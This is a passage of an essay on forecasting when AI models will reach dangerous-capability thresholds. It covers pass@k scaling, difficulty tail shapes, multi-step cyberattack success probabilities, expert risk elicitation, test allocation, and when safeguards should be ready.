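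Nine valid items remain unsolved. Suppose the model gets 100 more attempts at each and solves four of the items at least once. Later models will probably solve those four soon, which would bring the score to 94.7%. That score is 0.3 years away on the bell curve and 0.7 years away on the heavy-tailed curve from the earlier comparison, so the choice of curve hardly matters yet. Most of the difference between the two curves' later dates comes from the other five items.

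If a model fails an item a hundred times in a row, its chance of success is probably below 3%, but not necessarily zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proposes a method that records only that each never-solved item has a success rate below 1/n, where n is the number of attempts. The method then fits a distribution of success rates that puts the right share of items below 1/n. On synthetic data with a known answer, its estimate of how failures decline with more attempts had about a tenth of the error of an ordinary curve fit.

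*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the formula for that decline when the number of attempts k is large:

1 − pass@k ≈ c Γ(α) k^(−α)

Here c and α describe how many items have success rates close to zero, and Γ is the gamma function, whose value is constant for a given α. If α is 1, ten times as many attempts cut the share of unsolved items to a tenth. If α is 0.3, the same increase only halves that share. A low α therefore suggests that a better model would help more with the remaining items than more attempts would.

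### Difficulty as a range

The next step is to estimate how hard each of the nine items is. A forecaster can estimate models' abilities using only items that at least one of the three strongest reference models fails, as *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* does.

A single number for the difficulty of an extreme item can be badly misleading. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) compared single estimates with ranges of plausible values when choosing informative test items. With single estimates, a large share of items appeared to carry almost no information, especially for the weakest and strongest models. The two approaches could also rank items differently by how informative they were, with a correlation between rankings of 0.28 for a fairly weak model and −0.40 for a fairly strong one.

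When no model solves an item, the range of its possible difficulty has a lower limit but no upper limit. Other evidence, such as the number of tokens models use, may help rank these items. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of 820 tasks that each combine several cognitive skills, token use grew roughly exponentially with an item's estimated difficulty. Evaluators can count tokens even when every model fails, but the count could mislead them because a model may also reason at length about a question that has no answer.

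### From difficulty to dates

If ability grows by one unit a year, going from 90.4% to 99% takes 1.0 year if difficulty follows the bell curve and 4.1 years if it has the heavy tail. This calculation treats the 94 items as a sample from a larger set of similar tasks, since 93 of 94 is slightly less than 99%. Sampling error matters much less than the choice of curve. If the model could really solve only 87.4% of such tasks, the times would be 1.2 and 4.4 years.

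In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how tail shape affects predictions they could check. They tested models on 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, then predicted the highest chance of a harmful answer to any single request among 10,000 to 90,000. A bell curve fitted to the transformed results of all the test requests underestimated this risk 72% of the time. A line fitted to only the ten riskiest requests, based on extreme value theory, underestimated it 34% of the time. Its typical error was still a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the bell curve.

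This suggests fitting the tail to the most extreme items rather than to the middle of the distribution. But Jones and colleagues could calculate a small probability for every request, whereas an item that has never been solved provides only failures.

Growth may also speed up or slow down. If the yearly gain in ability starts at one unit and doubles every year, the wait shrinks to 0.8 years for the bell curve and 2.0 years for the heavy tail. If the gain halves every year instead, the wait is 1.8 years for the bell curve, and the model never reaches 99% with the heavy tail.

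Even estimates of the current speed can change quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection too.

To allow for errors of that size, suppose ability grows at a steady but unknown rate. The central estimate is one unit a year, and there is an 80% chance that the rate lies between 0.6 and 1.7 units. The table gives the number of years until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that models have reached the threshold:

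| Assumption about difficulty | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Heavy tail | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Equal weight on each | 0.7 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| One quarter bell curve, three quarters heavy tail | 0.9 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

Giving the bell curve a weight of one quarter, instead of using the heavy tail alone, brings the median forward by about seven months and the 10% date forward by 1.6 years, from 2.5 years away to 0.9. Even a forecaster who thinks the heavy tail is three times as likely as the bell curve should therefore allow for the threshold being less than a year away.

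The equal mix's median of 2.1 years is also misleading. It falls in the gap between the two curves' predictions, so models are unlikely to cross the threshold close to that date. A forecaster should publish the separate dates and their weights along with the median.

### Learning from the first solves

New results can shift the weights on the two curves. Over the next six months, each of the nine unsolved items has a 63% chance of being solved under the bell curve and a 34% chance under the heavy tail. If the curves start with equal weight and models solve three of the nine in that time, Bayes' rule lowers the bell curve's weight from 50% to 17%. If models solve seven instead, its weight rises from 50% to 96%.

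Those figures assume that ability grows at exactly one unit a year. With the uncertain growth rate used in the table, the weight moves only to about 27% or 88%, because fast progress through a heavy tail can resemble normal progress through a bell curve. An index based on other benchmarks can help distinguish between the two explanations.

A first solve also lets the forecaster estimate how hard the item is from the model's success rate over repeated attempts. Earlier failures could only set a minimum difficulty. If other items depend on the same skill, the forecaster should predict earlier dates for them too. Further solves can come quickly, as when models went from never completing AISI's Zero Energy network to completing it in every finished run.

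### One success or every step

The right date also depends on how a danger arises. If an attacker needs only one success and each independent try has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

If an attack instead has ten steps that must all succeed, and each has an independent 90% chance, the chance of completing it is

0.9^10 = 35%

One very hard step can block the whole attack. If nine steps each keep their 90% chance of success and the tenth has a 0.1% chance, the attack succeeds about once in 2,600 tries.

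So the hard tail may be almost irrelevant to one danger and decisive for another. Suppose each of the nine unsolved items in the made-up benchmark represents a dangerous ability. The table gives the median wait at one unit of ability a year:

| What the danger requires | Bell curve | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the nine | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| One particular item, chosen at random | 4 months | 10 months |
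| All nine | 1.1 years | 5.3 years |

The shape of the tail changes the wait by more than four years if the danger requires all nine abilities, but it hardly matters if any one of them is enough. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every difficulty estimate and still give very different dates because they have different attacks in mind.

The two probability formulas also assume that failures are independent. Suppose one of 100 targets is always vulnerable and the others never are. The average chance of success is still 1%, but an attacker who picks one target at random and tries it 100 times has only a 1% chance of succeeding, while one who tries each target once is certain to succeed. Similarly, running more copies of the same model may add little if they all make the same mistake.

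For a given success rate per step, an attack with many steps is more likely to succeed when failures share a cause than when they are independent. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent, a ten-step attack succeeds about 35% of the time. If 90% of runs go well at every step and the rest go badly at every step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

A real chain may also have harder steps towards the end. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps. If every step had been equally hard and the first failure had ended the run, a model with the same completion rate would have averaged about 18 steps. The higher average suggests the later steps caused more of the failures, though ten runs are too few to be sure.

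Evaluators should test whole attacks as well as separate skills. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 self-contained challenges at least once. On scenarios that require a complete attack, including planning and recovery from failures, its average success rate was 59%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts a challenge as solved after any success, while the second is an average. But a forecaster who saw only the first would know little about how the model performs on complete attacks.

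Human help can remove the hardest step. If a specialist reliably carries out the step that the model has only a 0.1% chance of completing, the attack's chance of success depends on the other nine steps and is 39%. A forecaster should give separate dates for when a model could succeed alone and when it could succeed with a skilled user. OpenAI's criterion for exploiting flaws excludes human help, so a skilled team using the model could become dangerous before the model meets that criterion.

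### Asking experts what a solved item means

These calculations give dates for solving items but don't show how much harm would follow. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, asked security experts to link the two. The study used five tasks from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve.

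The experts considered a criminal group that already has access to a large company's systems and wants to install malware. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI model could solve. Professional forecasters had estimated a 25% chance without AI. The experts estimated 30–35% with the models of early 2025 and 40–65% with a model that solved all of Cybench.

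Much of the uncertainty came from a disagreement about what the tasks show between the two groups the experts worked in. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve the hardest tasks would help them a great deal. The other replied that real malware development is much messier than isolated puzzles. More test results would not settle this dispute, and Murray and colleagues recommend measuring how much models help people with realistic work. The study was also small, with only seven experts answering every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood it.

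The experts also asked whether "can solve" meant once or consistently, and whether the model had one attempt or several. As the 63% example shows, the answers can greatly change the risk, so a forecaster should specify both conditions before asking for estimates.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They estimated the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the damage, then combined these into an expected yearly loss. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one kind of attack, and language models role-playing experts supplied the rest. In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. Systems that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks increased it much further.

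The estimates were least reliable for the hardest tasks. Human experts disagreed more as tasks became harder, and the language models' estimates fell further below the experts'. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), recommends giving a range for every quantity and using simulation to carry the uncertainty through to the final estimate. Splitting an attack into steps can also reveal a bottleneck where one new ability would make the whole attack possible, which helps the forecaster decide at the start which items matter. But expert estimates of harm don't show when a model will solve those items, so they can't replace item-level results.

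### Where to spend testing effort

Evaluators also have to choose which new tests to write. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this choice in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place dangerous abilities on a scale of severity, and r(u) measures how well the available tests detect an ability of severity u. If the threshold is T and a model's true level is y, the chance that testing misses the crossing is

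exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from T to y

Only tests between the threshold and the model's true level affect this chance. Passing a test below the threshold doesn't show that the model has crossed it, and the formula assumes that the model fails every test above its true level.

In one of their examples, the threshold is 5 on a scale that goes up to 10. If r is 0.5 everywhere, the chance of still missing the crossing when a model reaches level 10 is 8%. If evaluators have few tests above level 6, so that r falls to 0.1 there, the chance rises to 41%. If much better tests then raise r to 2 up to level 6, the chance falls to 9%, even with r still at 0.1 above that level.

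If evaluators instead put all their effort into testing for severe dangers, they would seriously underestimate models approaching the threshold and have little time to prepare. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing resources between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. Their numbers are only illustrative, and their model assumes a single scale of danger and no false alarms. It also assumes that tests take similar resources at every level of severity, although harder tests usually take more.

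For existing items, a forecaster has to decide how many attempts to make. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable. A forecaster who uses a rule like this should set a minimum number of attempts for items that have never been solved, because a short run of failures can look stable even if the model would succeed once in 50 tries.

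### Should evaluators publish item-level results?

Outside forecasters need more than average scores to carry out most of the seven steps. Jiang and colleagues argue for publishing item-level data, including questions, answers and scores. Their repository, OpenEval, holds more than 8 million responses to about 225,000 items from 64 datasets. In one old test of simple deduction, they found that the items grouped by which animal was the correct answer. Models' scores therefore partly reflected a preference for certain animals, which an average score would not have shown.

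The main objection is that developers may train on published questions, deliberately or by accident. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that evaluators should keep current questions secret but publish their procedures, such as how they choose question writers, check for leaks and retire old items. Hard questions are expensive to replace when they leak. In data from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation, the pay premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter.

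Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy increases the advantage of people who already have the data, and that open results help researchers detect contamination. This is a good argument for publishing results but a weaker one for publishing the questions, because most of the forecasting procedure needs only a table of each item's anonymous label, number of attempts and number of successes. Auditors need to read the questions, but they can do so under a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy matters more for tests of dangerous abilities, where the questions themselves may be hazardous.

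*GIM* combines 615 public items with 205 private ones. Its evaluators estimate each model's ability separately on the two sets and review any model whose estimates differ by more than twice the standard error of the difference. This comparison can reveal training on the public questions, and outsiders still have many items to study.

### Too late or too early

Even a well-constructed range doesn't determine when safeguards should be ready. Suppose each year of having them too early costs E, and each year of having them too late costs L. Waiting one more day saves money if models haven't yet reached the threshold and adds to the harm if they have. The expected costs balance on the date when the chance that models have reached the threshold equals

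E / (E + L)

If being late is as bad as being early, developers should aim for the median date. If being late is nine times as bad, they should aim for the 10% date, which is 0.7 years away with equal weight on the two curves. If it is 99 times as bad, they should aim for the 1% date, about five months away.

With the nine-to-one ratio, the decision depends on the 10% date, which is less sensitive than the median to the argument about tails. Cutting the weight on the bell curve from one half to one quarter delays the median by 17 months and the 10% date by about two months. But cutting it to zero delays the 10% date by nearly two years, so being certain of a heavy tail could be a serious mistake.

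Preparing too early also does harm. Strict safeguards can block legitimate security research, delay useful products and take staff away from work on other risks. Repeated false alarms may make people less willing to act on the next warning. The formula treats the harm from preparing too early or too late as proportional to the number of days early or late, which may be wrong if one successful attack could cause irreversible damage on the first day.

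Developers can limit the harm from a false alarm by designing and testing safeguards early, then waiting for stronger evidence before imposing the most disruptive restrictions. But the early work has to start soon enough. If safeguards take a year to build and the 10% date is 0.7 years away, a developer who considers being late nine times as bad as being early should have started more than three months ago.
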